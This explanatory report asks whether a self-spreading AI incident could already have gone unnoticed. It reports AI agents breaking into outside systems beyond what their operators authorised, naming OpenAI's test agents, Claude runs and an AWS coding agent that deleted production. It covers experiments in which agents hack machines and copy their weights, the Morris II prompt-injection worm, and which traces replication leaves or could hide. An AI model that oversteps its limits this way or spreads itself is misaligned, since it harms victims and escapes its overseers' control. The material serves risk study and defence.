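# Could a self-spreading AI incident already have happened without anyone noticing?

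## What does it mean for an AI incident to go unnoticed?

In a self-spreading AI incident, an AI system breaks into a computer and sets up a working copy of itself there, and the copy does the same to the next computer, with no person directing each step. Such an incident could go unnoticed because nobody saw any sign of it, or because somebody saw a slow server or an odd login, took it for ordinary crime or a fault, fixed it and closed the ticket. In the second case, a record of the incident exists but is labeled as something else.

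The known cases fall short of this. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the breach took place on 11–13 July and that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* recounts that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its Claude models had compromised three real organisations, the first in April. Anthropic had therefore held evidence of an AI intrusion for months before finding it.

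Nobody has publicly confirmed an AI that keeps copying itself from machine to machine outside a laboratory. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examined how outsiders might detect loss of control, which a United Nations scientific panel describes as a situation where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June that they knew of no confirmed real-world incident to check their methods against. The July breach arguably made that statement out of date for loss of control in general, but not for replication. On 9 October, Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) classed breaking into outside systems and breaking out of a test environment as having happened, and full escape as hypothetical. At the end of October, Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s,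 still placed self-replicating models "in the future" in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026). None of these people can see every network, so their statements show only that they knew of no confirmed case.

### Worms, agents and weights

A computer virus attaches itself to a file or program and spreads when someone opens the file or runs the program. Self-propagating software copies itself to further computers without a person acting each time. A worm is self-propagating software that spreads over a network. A botnet is a set of hijacked devices, often cheap household ones, that work together under someone's control. The Mirai botnet ran on routers and internet-connected cameras, and in 2016 its operators knocked Amazon, Reddit and Twitter offline for many users. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* puts a more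 recent botnet, Kimwolf, at over 1.8 million Android devices.

Programs like these follow fixed instructions. Mirai ran on several kinds of chip, but Bailey told Engadget that a person had to do some work for each new kind, at least recompiling the malware. A model doing that work would be new.

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools so it can act over many steps. The model receives text describing the task and the situation, then writes a command. A program called the harness executes the command and adds the result to the text. The model then processes the longer text and writes the next command, and this loop can repeat without a person.

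The model itself is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Inference means running a trained model to get output, either on one's own hardware or through a provider that sells access. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access, so unless someone steals the file, every step of an agent built on a closed model passes through some company's servers.

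A model's file size, which matters for what follows, is the number of weights times the storage each one takes. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, has 744 billion weights, which take up about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes each. A model with 9 billion weights takes up 18 gigabytes at two bytes each, or about 4.5 gigabytes if compressed to half a byte each.

Dwell time is the number of days between the start of an intrusion and its detection. Incident response is the work of confirming, containing, removing and investigating an intrusion. Responders search for indicators of compromise, which are known traces such as a file fingerprint or a network address. They also rely on endpoint detection, which is software that records what programs do on a computer and raises alarms. Dwell time ends when someone detects the intrusion, even if they misidentify it. If responders delete an AI agent, thinking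 it is a cryptocurrency miner, the case counts as a success in the statistics, perhaps with a short dwell time, although nobody noticed the AI.

### Three things called self-replicating AI

Strictly, a self-replicating AI is an agent that sets up a working copy of itself on another machine, and that copy can do the same. People use the phrase for at least three different things. For detection, it is useful to ask what has to move between machines and what has to keep running afterwards.

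One kind of self-spreading AI is a model that copies its own weights to a hijacked machine and runs there. Researchers have built such models in the lab. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* describes a Palisade Research study in which some models copied weights and harness to another computer on a controlled network. Clark's *Import AI 467* describes a University of Toronto prototype that runs its model on the graphics processors of the machines it has taken over. Once installed, such a copy needs a machine with enough memory, electricity and a network connection, but it needs no account or money, and no provider can switch it off. Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) also point out, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, that there is no central place to shut such a model down. They add that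 a copy might fetch its weights from a public download site, in which case a defender would see a download rather than a transfer between two victims.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted by Futurism, thinks that sending 100 gigabytes through a company network for every new machine would almost certainly reveal the intruder, and the experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* agree. That objection is good for large models on monitored networks, but it is much weaker for a 4.5-gigabyte file on a home network that nobody monitors, which is the setting that worries Zhou and Freeman. They think small models may be months away from managing the whole process.

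An agent could also spread without copying the model's weights. It would copy only its harness, instructions and accumulated notes, and each copy would call a model through a provider. These files might fit in a few megabytes, so the copying would be hard to notice. Each copy would need continued access to a model, through either a funded account or a stolen one. Criminals already trade in stolen access, but account holders tend to notice when it leads to very large bills. According to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, Google's incident-response firm Mandiant handled several cases in 2026 where thieves used up victims' model quotas and ran up fraudulent bills of more than $100,000 a day.

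Model providers are also well placed to notice. Bollinger and colleagues call the flow of requests to them "the single most reliable structural detection point currently available", because a small number of cloud companies run the most capable models. But an agent that can do its job with an open-weight model on a hijacked machine doesn't need to send requests to a provider, and Bollinger and colleagues accept that outsiders can see less as agents move onto local hardware.

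In the remaining case, a passage of text spreads, rather than an agent that copies itself. In 2024 researchers from Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and Intuit built Morris II, named after the Morris worm that disrupted the internet in 1988. Elgan's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* describes how it spreads. An email containing the passage arrives in a mailbox managed by an AI assistant, which stores it in the database it consults when writing replies. Later the assistant retrieves the passage while answering somebody else. The language model treats the passage as an instruction to repeat it in the reply and include personal data from the mailbox. The reply carries the text to the next assistant. The researchers also made the attack work with text hidden in an image. They tested it on ChatGPT, Gemini and the open model LLaVA in a controlled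 environment, never on a public email assistant, and Elgan reports no sighting in the wild.

Morris II spreads by copying a few lines of text, and it needs AI assistants that read messages from strangers and can send messages themselves. The victims pay for the inference. No new program appears on anyone's computer, so endpoint detection has little to detect, but the text remains readable in every mailbox it has passed through.

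All three differ from an AI that releases an ordinary worm. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* covers an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of one Claude model were each told to rewrite the same shared software in a different programming language. The agents deployed self-replicating malware against one another. If such malware had reached the internet, its victims would have found a conventional worm with no model weights, prompt or calls to an AI provider, and the only evidence of an AI would have been on the machine where the worm started.

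Even careful work can apply these labels loosely. Zhou and Freeman describe the October experiment as end-to-end replication. But as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out, GLM-5.2 stayed on a separate server and installed a far smaller model on each of eight emulated Android devices. The smaller model was not a copy of GLM-5.2 and could not continue the chain of replication alone. Bailey called the framing "somewhat of a misnomer". He expects a real AI botnet to work more like a dropper, malware that gains a foothold and then installs other code, in this case a small coordination tool that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. If he is right, most infected devices would hold something that looks much like an ordinary bot, and an investigator who examined one might find no AI on it.

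An AI can also copy itself without lasting. Suppose each copy sets up on average *R* further copies before it fails or someone removes it. Then *N* copies become *N* × *R*ⁿ after *n* generations. After ten generations, a hundred copies shrink to about 35 if *R* is 0.9 and grow to about 259 if *R* is 1.1. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports the same condition from Anthropic, that the network keeps growing if infected devices infect enough others. A self-sustaining AI needs an *R* of at least one and a steady supply of computing power. An outbreak with a lower *R* would die out, possibly before anyone looked, so a self-spreading incident could have happened even if no copies are still running today.

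### Observed, recognised, attributed, disclosed

For the public to learn of an incident, someone has to observe a trace of it, recognise an AI as the cause, attribute the AI to whoever built or ran it, and disclose the finding. Any of these steps can fail even if the others would have worked. The four cases that follow are invented.

A television box in a rented flat runs part of an AI model every night. Films stutter, and after a few weeks the tenant throws the box away and buys another. The box keeps no log and nobody monitors the router's traffic, so the tenant notices the stuttering but nobody sees evidence that could reveal its cause.

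A hospital technician gets further. She finds an unfamiliar program that keeps a server's graphics processor busy around the clock. Cryptocurrency miners are common and do the same, so she wipes the disk and reinstalls the system, which also deletes the model's weights. She noticed the program but didn't recognise what it was, a mistake a reasonable person could easily make. Something similar may have happened in 2026, when OpenAI's agents used at least ten more outside websites to pass messages. Satter and Seetharaman (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reported for Reuters that the behaviour was in some ways closer to spam than to hacking. Website owners who delete spam have no particular reason to wonder what wrote it.

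Staff at a university find working notes on a hijacked machine, and a language model plainly wrote them. They identify the model, but it is an open-weight one that many people have downloaded, and there is no customer account to trace. Everyone involved knows that an AI hijacked the machine, but not whether a criminal, a careless student or nobody was directing it.

The last case is a software firm whose coding agent finds a password during a routine job and uses it to log in to a supplier's server. An engineer sees this in the firm's logs. The firm tightens the agent's permissions, its lawyers find no duty to report, and the supplier never hears of it. The hospital's disk is gone, but this firm's logs survive, so a regulator or a departing employee could still make the incident public.

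Real incidents don't have to follow these steps in order. Anthropic had no trouble with attribution because the transcripts were its own, but nobody had looked at them closely enough.

### Whose purpose the agent serves

Who can notice an incident depends largely on whether the agent is doing what its operator wants. A criminal who sends an agent to break into companies knows about the incident from the start and has good reason to hide it. The others who might notice are the victims, security firms and, if the agent calls a provider's model, the provider. The operator's own logs are the best record, but others can't see them unless the operator makes a mistake. In 2026, one operator left a server unsecured, and Google's investigators found on it a system called exploit_agent, which automatically finds software flaws and attacks them. The investigators judge that such attack frameworks still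 sacrifice stealth for speed, and according to TechRadar they expect that to change.

When an agent acts against its operator's intent, the operator has the transcripts and no motive to hide the facts from itself, but it may not be reading the transcripts. The agent doesn't have to be hostile. OpenAI called the July intrusion an unintended byproduct of models trying to solve a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had set the task, and the agents pursued it by means that nobody had authorised. The victim may find it hard to tell such an intrusion from a hostile one. An operator that finds out still has to decide whether to tell anyone, and the news is embarrassing.

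Bollinger and colleagues distinguish another case, in which an agent that an institution has properly installed gradually goes beyond its assigned task. The agent uses valid credentials on systems where it belongs, so tools that look for intruders have little to flag. Their example is an Amazon Web Services coding agent that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025, deleted and rebuilt the production environment, and caused a 13-hour outage. People noticed because the service went down, but an agent that created a spare account for itself would have caused no outage.

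The two situations can also combine. A criminal might start an agent and then lose track of it, as creators of conventional worms have done. The criminal would know how the incident began but not where the copies had gone, and reporting it would mean confessing to a crime.

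## Can current AI systems spread from machine to machine, and what traces does that leave?

Current AI systems can spread from machine to machine on test networks that researchers made easy to break into. In these tests, AI agents have broken into a second computer, installed a working model on it and, in some runs, continued from it to a third. The researchers left out the firewalls and alarms that a company would normally have, so the results are better evidence of what agents can do after a break-in than of how often a break-in would succeed.

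### Copying a model to another computer

Early experiments tested whether models could copy themselves without having to break into another computer. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China gave two open-weight models access to a Linux command line and told them to replicate, either on the same computer or on one connected to it. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 50% of attempts and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B in 90%, according to *AI se umí zduplikovat! Čínští vědci ověřili dva modely*, a report by the Czech technology site Živě.cz. One agent shut itself down when it restarted the computer to try to fix a problem.

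Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks from the UK AI Security Institute that test whether a model can obtain resources such as computing power, get hold of model weights, install a copy, and keep it running for a long time. The team tested five leading models and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many of the steps involved.

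RepliBench scored those parts separately. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the Palisade Research study from May, tested them together and added a break-in. Each run used two isolated environments that represented two machines. One ran the agent, and the other ran a web application with a single, easily exploited security flaw. The researchers told the agent to break in, find the login details stored in the application, and install a model on the target. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

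Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs (6%). Opus 4.5 succeeded in 6 of 37 (16%), and Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%). OpenAI's models went from 0 of 47 for GPT-5 to 12 of 36 (33%) for GPT-5.4. These figures exclude runs where the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it succeeded in only 15% of all its runs.

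The 81% figure is for Claude installing an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, rather than copying itself, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private. Models copied their own weights less often. Qwen3.5-122B did so in 9 of 47 runs (19%), and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B, running on a single data-centre graphics processor, did so in 16 of 48 (33%).

Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but transferred the weights in only 8. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of 36 runs and transferred the weights in all 35. So the jump from 6% to 81% came almost entirely from better copying and installing. The target was too easy to break into to distinguish the models on that step, and the jump is very little evidence of how they would do against a harder one.

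### Spreading through a network

A working copy may not be able to spread further, so Air and colleagues launched new attacks from successful copies. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs against a second machine and 6% against a third, again excluding refusals. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a server in Canada and moved through the United States and Finland to India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave it one prompt at the start and did not intervene after that.

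Air and colleagues set up each machine so that the next target was always at the same address, so the agents never had to look for a victim. They think that finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable graphics processors would probably be the main bottleneck on the real internet. Palisade's simulator projects 13,000 replicas in twelve hours, which should be read as an upper limit. To get there from one copy, the number would have to double about every 53 minutes, with no failures and no shortage of victims.

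*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes the prototype that University of Toronto researchers built with partners at other institutions. The team tested it on a simulated company network of 33 machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices, each with at least one known flaw or bad setting. In each of 15 runs, they released one agent and left it to explore the network alone for seven days.

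On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines and got copies of itself running on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Guan and colleagues report that it broke into 73.8% of the machines, though 23.1 of 33 is 70%. The chain of copies averaged about five generations and reached seven at most.

Single attempts to take over a machine succeeded only 44% of the time. In most failures, the agent correctly identified the target's weakness but then made mistakes in the code it wrote. Other copies of the worm retried the same machines, and enough of them succeeded for it to keep spreading. It spread slowly, using hundreds of model calls per target and taking about five days to reach half the network.

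The worm is designed so that a machine with a strong graphics processor runs the model, and copies on weaker machines send requests to it. In the week-long runs, however, all the copies used a shared pool of graphics processors because the team had only 30. Those runs therefore did not show the worm running entirely on hardware it had taken over. In a separate test, the agent installed the model on a newly hijacked machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

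The researchers also wrote tools that handled most of the copying, because the agent made many mistakes when copying itself. With these tools, it copied itself to 88% of the machines it had broken into. The network made spreading easier because every machine could reach every other one, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. The paper is a preprint that has not completed peer review.

The Toronto team added three machines with flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. Given public information about those flaws, the agent took control in 41 of 67 attempts. An ordinary worm stops spreading once people patch the flaws its author chose, but the team argues on CleverHans that patching one flaw would not stop theirs, because it looks for another way in.

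### Running on cheap devices

Palisade and Toronto both relied on data-centre graphics processors, which few machines have. Anthropic's October experiments tested how far a model could get without them. Zhou and Freeman split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. At that speed, a 500-word answer takes nearly half an hour.

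They also tested whether a small model, Qwen3.5-9B (9 billion weights), could get itself running on unfamiliar hardware. It set up inference on 8 of 9 types, from hobbyist boards to server processors.

Tom's Hardware reports that in the spreading test on eight emulated Android devices, GLM-5.2 installed the small model on all eight in four of five trials and on seven in the other. The break-in was trivial because the researchers had left a maintenance port open with no password. Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that Zhou and Freeman therefore treat the result as an upper bound.

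No other open-weight model in the test finished the sequence without GLM-5.2's direction. GLM-5.2 can manage the spreading but is far too big for a television box, and the models that might fit make too many mistakes. In his own experiment, Saxton put one of the very smallest models, with 1 billion weights in a 768-megabyte file, on the cheap computer that runs his lights and gave it a list of three devices it could control. It followed his rules for a while, then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and doesn't exist.

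Zhou and Freeman expect models of up to 30 billion weights to match GLM-5.2's present level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The projection uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many general benchmarks. It's a reasonable first guess, but a model can improve on general benchmarks without becoming reliable at this particular job, and the television boxes would still be slow. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic estimates that setting up inference while running on such boxes would take the 9-billion-weight model 28 to 51 hours and the 26-billion-weight model 71 to 150 hours.

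### What replication leaves behind

To spread, an agent has to scan the network for other machines and try to get into them. Given the success rates so far, that means a lot of failed logins and attacks. The Toronto worm failed more than half the time on a network where every machine had a flaw. On an ordinary network, where many machines have no flaw the agent can use, it would probably fail much more often for each success and leave more failed attempts in the records.

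The other traces depend on where the model runs.

| Design | Data sent to each new machine | What keeps running there | Regular contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy on a server with graphics processors | Tens to hundreds of gigabytes | An inference server that fills the graphics memory | The next targets |
| Light copy that uses the model on another hijacked machine | The agent's program and supporting software | A small program | The machine with the model, hundreds of times per target |
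| Model split across household devices | A share of a file of several gigabytes or more | Heavy load on a weak processor for hours or days | The other devices, for every token |
| Light copy that calls a commercial provider | Perhaps a few megabytes | A small program | The provider, through a paid or stolen account |

For the designs that move weights, the size of the file sets a minimum on the traffic. Take a 20-gigabyte model, which is about what Qwen3.6-27B would come to at three quarters of a byte per weight. A byte is eight bits, so the file is 160 gigabits. Suppose that an office has a line of 1 gigabit per second in both directions, and that a home can download at 100 megabits per second and upload at 20. These speeds are assumptions, and real transfers run somewhat slower than the line allows. The office line then needs 160 seconds. The home line needs about 27 minutes to receive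 the file and more than two hours to send it. The same arithmetic for other models gives these times:

| File | Office line | Home, receiving | Home, sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 GB (9 billion weights, compressed) | 36 seconds | 6 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 20 GB | 2 min 40 s | 27 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| 119 GB (Palisade's Qwen3.5-122B) | 16 minutes | 2 h 39 min | 13 hours |
| 1.5 TB (GLM-5.2) | 3 h 20 min | 33 hours | 7 days |

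In the office, the transfer is over before anyone could react, so a defender would have to notice the volume afterwards. Twenty gigabytes is odd between two machines that normally exchange emails and documents, but not between two that store backups. At home, receiving 20 gigabytes looks much like downloading a video game. Sending it is more unusual, because it would fill the outgoing line for two hours and disturb any video call in the house. Sending the model to ten other machines would mean uploading 200 gigabytes, which would take about 22 hours. The home machine would upload almost nothing if the new machines downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead. This happened in some of Palisade's runs, though nothing in the prompt suggested it.

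How useful the volume is as a clue therefore depends on where the transfer happens. Air and colleagues list large transfers, unusual use of graphics processors, new inference servers and scanning as signs defenders could look for. They also point out that companies working on AI, which are the ones with suitable graphics processors, move large models and start inference servers every day. Their agents varied the transfer method and set up each copy differently, so searching for one known file layout would miss some copies.

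The Toronto worm left other conspicuous traces. It called back at regular intervals over unusual network ports, added new login keys to the machines it took over, and reused stolen passwords across machines. It was deliberately built without concealment, and Guan and colleagues warn that a real attacker could use the same model to hide such traces. An attacker could change the port, but the hundreds of model calls per target would be harder to remove because they come from the way the agent works, although better models might need fewer.

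The worm also rewrote its own code several times, so the researchers didn't trust its logs and checked each machine from outside as well. An investigator who had only the records from an infected machine couldn't trust them either.

On household devices, the processor load may be the most noticeable sign. A television box that spends 28 hours or more setting up a model will probably play films poorly during that time. Zhou and Freeman think that a replicator would have to trade speed against stealth. According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, they list multi-gigabyte transfers to newly infected devices and unusual traffic between machines as signs. Tom's Hardware claims that the traffic would make the activity "very easy to detect". That may be true on a monitored network, but its article gives no figure for the traffic between boxes, which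 depends on how the model is split.

The victim of a light copy that calls a provider might see only a small program and encrypted requests to a well-known AI company, which many offices already send all day.

### The dispute over feasibility

Michael Bailey's complaint about the word "self-replicating" is fair for Anthropic's spreading test and for Palisade's Claude and GPT runs, because the agents installed a different model from the one running them. It doesn't apply to the Qwen runs, where the model copied its own weights to the next machine and the copy sometimes attacked another machine.

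Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at HIM Business School, told Live Science that Palisade's result was "more a worm with a planner attached, not consciousness scaling". That description is good, but the result is hardly less relevant to someone defending a network. In response to the general criticism that the test conditions were unrealistic, Air and colleagues accept that their targets were simple and lacked normal defences, but argue that AI break-in skills are improving independently of the copying they set out to test.

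In all of these experiments, the researchers also told the agents to spread. Air and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even as measured capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. That finding offers some reassurance about an AI spreading by its own choice, but less about criminals, who can tell it to spread.

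Experts outside Anthropic disagreed about the October work. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Reuters that the research was technically interesting but that running a model on cheap televisions is not in itself a major threat, and he suggested that Anthropic had exaggerated somewhat (Mediafax, *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate*). Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was more worried, because such a worm could find its own ways in and would be hard to stop. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario worth studying but said that nobody knows how likely it is.

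Zhou and Freeman concede, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*). But they argue that slow replicators would still matter as an early sign of faster ones that can get into better-protected machines.

Tom's Hardware makes the most detailed case that a household replicator would be impractical. Two million television boxes would provide about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre processors, and setting them all up would take around 6,300 years of agent time. The low output is a real weakness in the scenario for anyone who wants raw computing power. The setup time is a weaker objection because 6,300 years is the combined work of every agent. A growing population would share that work, so the calendar time could be far shorter. Each new generation would still take days, whereas a conventional worm needs seconds or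 minutes.

Researchers also disagree about which step is hardest. GovAI's *Report Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* identifies the main bottleneck as developing "elite exploits", which are attacks that work against widely used software, give the attacker high privileges and need no action from the user. A worm would probably need something like that to cause billions of dollars of damage. Guan and colleagues, responding to a similar emphasis on undiscovered flaws, note that most real attacks use known flaws, missing patches and bad settings, and their worm used nothing else. A slow worm that targets neglected machines could perhaps manage with those. How far it would spread depends on how many such machines it could find, which the Toronto experiment didn't measure because the researchers gave every machine a flaw.

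## How long has ordinary malware stayed hidden?

Ordinary malware has stayed hidden for anything from a few minutes to more than twenty years. People noticed the fastest worms almost at once because they overloaded computers and networks. The malware that lasted longest had few targets and caused no damage that its victims recognised. People usually discovered it by accident, or because a researcher went back through old files.

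### Worms that overloaded the network

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the Morris worm on the evening of 2 November 1988. He programmed it to skip computers that were already running a copy, except one time in seven. Copies piled up on the same machines, and within hours computers across the United States were too busy to respond. The worm deleted nothing, so it might have stayed hidden much longer if it had reinfected machines less often.

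The Slammer worm spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. In its first minute, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and it reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet in about ten minutes. It had no destructive function, but its copies sent so much traffic while scanning for new machines to infect that networks failed and some cash machines stopped working.

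The AI worms that researchers have built spread far more slowly than Slammer, so they probably wouldn't cause the same kind of traffic flood. Slower, quieter malware is a better precedent for them.

### Stuxnet and its predecessor

Stuxnet was a worm that sabotaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium and hid its changes from the engineers who ran them. The antivirus company Symantec dates the earliest sample of the main version to June 2009. A year later, on 17 June 2010, Sergey Ulasen of VirusBlokAda, a small security firm in Belarus, opened a report about a customer's computer in Iran that kept restarting. The computer appeared to have a virus (Zetter, 2011), which turned out to be Stuxnet.

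Ulasen may not have been the first to see the worm. According to Symantec's timeline, the company's software had previously detected it as "Trojan Horse", a generic label for malicious programs. Nobody had realised that the file belonged to one of the most complex pieces of malware of its time.

Symantec started monitoring Stuxnet's traffic on 20 July 2010 and had counted about 100,000 infected computers by 29 September. The attackers had aimed at only five organisations, which Symantec worked out from the record each copy carried of the computers it had passed through. Using 3,280 samples, the company traced about 12,000 infections back to ten starting points.

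The March 2010 version caused 69% of those infections. Its first recorded infection was on 23 March, 86 days before Ulasen opened the report. The June 2009 version had fewer ways to spread and went unnoticed for longer.

An even earlier version of Stuxnet stayed hidden for more than five years. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, 2013) describes a copy that someone submitted to a public malware-scanning service on 15 November 2007. The attackers had registered its control servers in November 2005. This version spread only inside project files for Siemens industrial software, which engineers carried on USB drives or sent to one another. During an attack it replayed normal readings it had recorded earlier, so the plant's staff would have seen nothing wrong.

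Twenty days after installation, it caused one visible symptom by crashing the computer to force a restart. Anyone who saw the blue error screen would have had little reason to suspect a worm, because Windows crashes had many other causes.

One version of Stuxnet was programmed to stop spreading on 4 July 2009, and nobody identified it until after it had stopped. McDonald and colleagues add that other versions are known to have existed that nobody has recovered.

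### A sabotage tool from 2005

SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes a case with an even longer delay. Fast16 is a sabotage tool whose files date from June to August 2005. The Hacker News (2026) reported its discovery in April 2026, more than 20 years later.

Fast16 altered engineering software as the computer loaded it, so that high-precision calculations came out slightly wrong. SentinelOne's closest matches for the targeted software were three programs used for work such as crash testing, structural analysis and modelling water. A second component copied the tool to other Windows computers on the same network. SentinelOne thinks the copying was meant to hide the sabotage, because an engineer who repeated a calculation on a neighbouring machine would get the same wrong answer.

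Evidence of fast16 had been public for years. Someone uploaded its self-spreading component to VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted files through many antivirus programs, nearly a decade before the report. Even in 2026, only one of those programs flagged it, with limited confidence. The name also appeared in files that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked from the US National Security Agency in April 2017. One file listed drivers (low-level system programs) that the agency's operators might find on a target's computer, and the entry for fast16 included the words "nothing to see here". Someone at the agency evidently knew what fast16 was, or at least knew that operators should leave it alone.

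Kamluk and Guerrero-Saade connected the file with the name while investigating something else. They knew that several advanced groups had built Lua, a small programming language, into their malware, and they wanted to find the earliest example. Compiled Lua code starts with the same few bytes, so they searched collections of malware from the mid-2000s for those bytes. One result looked like an ordinary Windows service. It contained a folder path left over from the developers' computer that included the name fast16.

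The fast16 code stayed unrecognised for twenty years, but nobody knows how long it was active, and SentinelOne hasn't identified a victim. The twenty-year figure relies on 2005 timestamps, which a developer can falsify. McDonald and colleagues found that most timestamps in Stuxnet 0.5 were unreliable. The rest of fast16's code does fit the 2005 date, since its driver can't run on Windows 7 or anything later. But that also means fast16 had probably stopped working on most computers long before 2026.

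### What led to each discovery

Other famous cases were also discovered indirectly. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found the spying tool Flame in 2012 while looking for a different program that was wiping computers in the Middle East. It noticed another spying tool, Careto, because it tried to exploit a flaw in Kaspersky's own products. In December 2020 the security firm FireEye investigated a break-in on its own network after staff questioned a new phone registered to an employee's account. The firm traced the break-in to an update of SolarWinds' network-management software. Intruders had tampered with the update, which had gone out to thousands of organisations.

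Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, used very little malware. Its members logged in with valid accounts and used tools already on the computers. Microsoft made the campaign public in May 2023 and dated its start to mid-2021. US agencies later said the group had been inside some networks for at least five years.

| Case | Earliest known activity | Discovery | Time hidden | Who found it, and how |
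|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 25 January 2003 | Same day | Minutes | Network operators, from the flood of traffic |
| Morris worm | 2 November 1988 | Same night | Hours | Administrators, from overloaded computers |
| SolarWinds | March 2020 (tampered updates) | December 2020 | 9 months | FireEye, from a break-in on its own network |
| Stuxnet, main version | June 2009 | 17 June 2010 | 1 year | VirusBlokAda, from a computer that kept restarting |
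| Volt Typhoon | Mid-2021 | May 2023 | 2 years, and at least 5 in some networks | Microsoft, in intrusions that used valid accounts |
| Flame | About 2008 (earliest samples) | May 2012 | About 4 years | Kaspersky, while looking for other malware |
| Stuxnet 0.5 | 15 November 2007 (upload) | 2013 | Over 5 years | Symantec, which already knew the later versions |
| Careto | 2007 | February 2014 | About 7 years | Kaspersky, from an attack on its own products |
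| fast16 | 2005 (file dates) | April 2026 | Over 20 years | SentinelOne, from a search of old malware |

Some of the starting dates mark a known infection, while others mark only the day someone compiled or uploaded a file. SolarWinds and Volt Typhoon were also not self-spreading. A software supplier unknowingly distributed the malicious code in the SolarWinds case, and people broke into each network in the Volt Typhoon case.

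### A search through old download records

A list of famous cases can't show how long malware typically stays hidden. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) tried to find out by searching systematically for attacks that everyone had missed. They studied zero-day attacks, which use a software flaw before anyone has publicly disclosed it. No patch exists yet, and antivirus programs generally have no signature for the attack (a pattern that identifies known malware).

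The study depended on a log that Symantec had kept since February 2008. The log recorded the programs users downloaded on 11 million computers, whether or not anyone suspected those programs at the time. It held 32 billion reports about roughly 300 million different files.

Bilge and Dumitras started with publicly known flaws and listed the malware that exploited each one. They took the fingerprints of that malware's files from antivirus records and searched the download log for them. If a file had appeared on someone's computer before the flaw became public, they counted it as a zero-day attack.

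"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study, identified 18 software flaws that attackers had used before the flaws were publicly disclosed. For 11 of them, the study found no earlier report of such use. The attacks had lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a median of eight months and a mean of 312 days (about ten months).

For 15 of the 18 flaws, attacks showed up on fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, and for several, on only one. But Bilge and Dumitras report that Conficker, a worm that spread through a Windows flaw, infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months without being detected.

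They advise treating the durations as lower bounds, because an attack could have started before the log began. This matters most for the two most widespread attacks, both of which appear in the log's first month.

Some durations could also be too long, because the method links a file to a flaw through the malware's name, and malware can gain new abilities while keeping its name. For example, the 30-month figure is for a flaw in Windows shortcut files that Stuxnet made famous. According to Symantec, the earliest Stuxnet sample didn't use that flaw. The first use in Symantec's timeline is by another piece of malware in November 2008, which would make the period about 20 months. A file's presence in the log also doesn't prove that it ever ran.

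The results still give a rough idea of how many zero-days had been missed. Only 7 of the 18 flaws, or 39%, were already known as zero-days. Symantec's analysts had separately listed 43 zero-days for the same four years. (The 2012 paper gives the total as 31, but its yearly counts add up to 43.) If those 43 were also 39% of the real total, that total would be about 110. In a shorter account, *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013), Bilge and Dumitras suggest there were "perhaps more than twice as many" zero-days as people had thought.

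The 18 flaws weren't a fair sample, though that estimate treats them as one. The method covered only Windows software. It missed attacks through websites, many files that changed with each copy, and any attack whose flaw nobody ever disclosed.

### Median dwell time

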